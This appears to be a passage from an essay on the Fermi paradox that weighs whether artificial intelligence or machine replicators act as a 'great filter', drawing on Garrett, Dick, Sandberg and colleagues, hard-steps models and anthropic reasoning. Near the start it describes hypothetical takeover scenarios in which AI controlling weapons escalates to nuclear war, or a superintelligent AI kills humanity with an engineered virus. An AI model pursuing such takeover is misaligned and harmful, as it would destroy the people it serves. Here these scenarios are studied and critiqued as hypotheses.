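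Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival powers give AI control of their weapons, and the AI escalates a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. This would explain the silence, but it doesn't require a machine replicator, or even a disobedient AI. In the other, a superintelligent AI decides that people are a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus, which would leave the AI in charge of the planet.

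Garrett recognises that machine civilisations would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes their absence as further evidence for the filter. But he gives no reason why an AI capable of eliminating its creators would then regularly die out too, and without one, the extinction of AIs can't explain why we detect no civilisations.

His proposed remedy, settling other planets, is also less reliable against AI than against an asteroid. A settlement on Mars would presumably use software from Earth, and a radio signal can carry new software there in less than half an hour.

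### Machines that survive unseen

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who co-edited the volume containing Blackmore's chapter, expects most civilisations to survive as machines. His argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick 2003) starts from the ages of stars. The oldest Sun-like stars in our galaxy formed 10 to 11 billion years ago. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, it could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago.

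Dick then assumes that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so or be outcompeted, and that this leads to artificial intelligence within about a thousand years of the first computers. A civilisation that lasted a billion years would therefore be biological for only a millionth of that time, so he concludes that "only one in a million civilizations are biological".

Dick's fraction depends entirely on civilisations surviving. If Garrett is right that civilisations die within 200 years, few would become machines on Dick's timetable. Both expect AI to arrive early in a civilisation's history, but they disagree about what is left afterwards.

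Dick suggests that machine civilisations would have little reason to send messages to creatures like us and might prefer to listen. They also wouldn't need planets, so astronomers may be looking in the wrong places. These possibilities could explain why nobody has picked up a message, but not why machines haven't visibly colonised the galaxy. Dick acknowledges that roaming machines might raise their own Fermi question, but he thinks it could have new answers because machines may not think as biological creatures do.

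Garrett has since offered an explanation that doesn't need civilisations to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposes that they advance so fast that we can detect them only briefly. If α is the rate at which technology improves, and K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels that our instruments can detect, the detectable period is

τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α.

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which is roughly 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, a civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, the civilisation is detectable for about 100 years, and if AI reduces the doubling time to one year, for about 20. With the same optimistic values as before, a 20-year period gives an N of 0.2, even if the civilisations last for billions of years.

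Within two years, one astronomer used nearly the same equation to argue both that we detect no signals from other civilisations because they die early and that we detect none because they survive for a long time but are detectable only briefly. Both explanations fit because the equation includes only the time for which a civilisation is detectable, so we can't tell from the lack of signals alone whether AI destroys civilisations or makes them harder to find.

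The later model has weaknesses too. Garrett accepts that growth can slow down, that old equipment may stay in use, and that a civilisation might build a beacon that runs for thousands of years. Large machines would also give off waste heat however advanced they were, so he recommends looking for that heat.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation which survived AI would probably send out at least a few discreet probes or archives, because even a cautious machine could have reasons to preserve knowledge or reduce the risk of extinction. Such probes would be much harder to detect than an interstellar empire.

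Machines might also stop when their creators die out. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes that falling birth rates eventually end civilisations and that their machines, being only tools, then stop working. He infers that machines never become conscious, since we would otherwise see them colonising the universe. That doesn't follow, because a replicator can spread without being conscious, as viruses do. But if machines never learned to maintain themselves, his scenario would explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

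All these explanations are hard to defend because they have to apply to nearly every civilisation. A single conspicuous exception could fill the galaxy. But searches so far have ruled out only the most conspicuous exceptions. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. The visibility objection is therefore strong against machines that take over whole galaxies, but weaker against machines that stay around one distant star.

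### An empty galaxy without a filter ahead

These theories may have nothing to explain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the lack of signs of other civilisations seems surprising mainly because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation and ignore how uncertain those guesses are.

They illustrate this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising around a star. Each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for all nine, one star in a billion has a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few very low values make the product tiny.

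Real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how often life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues used ranges they thought reflected current knowledge, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. A few very optimistic combinations of values raised the average. Before considering the silence, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent. Taking the silence into account raises it to between 53 and 99.6 per cent. The lowest figure is based on finding no signals around a thousand stars, and the highest on nobody having settled our part of the galaxy.

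Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence changes their estimate of how often life begins far more than their estimate of how long civilisations last. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median probability of life on a suitable planet falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. The median lifetime of a civilisation starts at about a million years and falls by at most about half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

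Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the transition to machine replicators nearly always destroys both the machines and their creators. If it doesn't, assume we could easily see any surviving machines elsewhere. Suppose also that there is an even chance that life is too rare for anyone else to have got this far. We would then expect to see no machines if life is rare (50 per cent), or if life is common but the transition is deadly (another 5 per cent). Seeing none raises the chance that the transition is deadly from 10 per cent to 10/55, or 18 per cent.

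If we were 99 per cent sure that life was common, the same silence would raise the probability that civilisations fail at this step from 10 to 92 per cent. Blackmore's inference therefore depends much more on what we know about the chemistry of early life than on what we know about machines.

Sandberg and colleagues rely on assumptions that others could reject. They say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million), or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were "radically uncertain". They assumed that this fraction lay between 1 and 100 per cent. Someone who thinks that as few as one civilisation in a billion might survive the arrival of machine replicators would use a much wider range, and would then learn more from our failure to detect other civilisations. But that person would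 need a separate reason to take such odds seriously.

### Hard steps

A different argument that intelligent life is rare is based on how late humans appeared. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that Earth is about five billion years old and that the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in all. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared sooner, so Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then run out of time, and the few that succeed would tend to do so late. He attributed the delay to one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a star lasts.

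We can't infer how unlikely a hard step was from how long the fossil record shows it took on Earth. Hanson explains why with an analogy. Suppose people have an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. But among the rare people who open all five in time, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average. The hardest lock seems no harder than the one before it, because anyone who took longer on it ran out of time.

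In 2025, Mills and colleagues challenged the idea that there were any hard steps. They argue that for most of Earth's history, the surface was unsuitable for people and for some of the life that had to come before them, such as complex cells and animals. For example, complex cells need oxygen, which took a very long time to build up in the air. In their view, each kind of life could have evolved fairly readily once conditions allowed, and humans appeared late because the planet became suitable for them late.

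The paper offers a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but doesn't claim to disprove it. If the alternative is right, Hanson has one less reason to place the filter in the past, and a danger still ahead becomes somewhat more likely. But Sandberg and colleagues based their uncertainty about life's origin largely on chemistry, so the new model doesn't remove it.

Mills and colleagues also compare eight published lists of possible hard steps, meaning steps that seldom happen. Only the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens* appear in all eight, and these roughly correspond to the arrival of Blackmore's first and second replicators. But evidence that new replicators seldom arise would not show that they are dangerous once they do, which is Blackmore's concern.

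### What survivors can learn from their own survival

Blackmore points out that life on Earth got through the arrival of the first replicator and humans got through the second. Asked whether we will get through the third, she answers, "I don't know." Our past survival offers little reassurance, because observers always find that their own ancestors survived.

Suppose that culture arises on 1,000 planets. If each species has a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, about 900 will survive. If the chance is only 1 per cent, about ten will. In both cases, each surviving species finds only survival in its own past, so it can't tell from that alone whether culture was fairly safe or almost always fatal.

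The same bias can hide near misses. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a supervolcano that might erupt and that humans might survive. The same calculation applies to a new replicator. If the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent and the chance of surviving it is 10 per cent, then of 1,000 species, 500 have no catastrophe, 450 die in one and 50 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving species, or 9 per cent, find a catastrophe in their past, although half of all the species had one. By this reasoning, the lack of evidence that culture nearly wiped out our ancestors is not very reassuring.

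*Anthropic shadow* concludes from this kind of reasoning that people systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left no observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) denies that this bias exists, objecting that looking only at the historical record neglects the evidence that survival itself provides.

In the supervolcano example, suppose P is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent, Q is still 10 per cent, and we find no catastrophe in our past. If we take our survival for granted, 91 per cent of survivors would have a clean record in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so the chance that P is the lower value rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. If we count survival as evidence too, we compare the 500 species in 1,000 that would survive with a clean record in the first case with the 900 in 1,000 in the second. The chance then rises to 64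 per cent, the same as if we had ignored the bias.

Whether we count our own existence as evidence makes an even bigger difference when we estimate a species' chance of surviving culture. Suppose we start out thinking that this chance is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 1 per cent. If we take our existence for granted, the two remain equally likely. If we count it as evidence, we compare the 900 species in every 1,000 that would survive in the first case with the ten that would survive in the second, and become about 99 per cent sure that culture was fairly safe.

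The self-indication assumption treats our existence as evidence for theories in which more observers exist. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* combines it with the absence of any sign of other civilisations to argue that the filter, the step that stops almost all life from spreading through space, probably lies in our future. Suppose that in one possible universe a million civilisations reach our stage and none gets further, while in another only one reaches our stage but it can easily continue. Both would look empty to us now, but the assumption favours the first by a million to one because a million times as many civilisations are in our position. This suggests that civilisations reach our stage easily and usually fail at the next step. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept the assumption.

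Evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival would avoid part of this dispute. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found such evidence for disasters that destroy whole planets from outside. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed before Earth did. Because Earth formed fairly late, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. Astronomers can estimate when other planets formed, but they know of no other planet where culture has begun, so nobody can make a similar calculation for new replicators.
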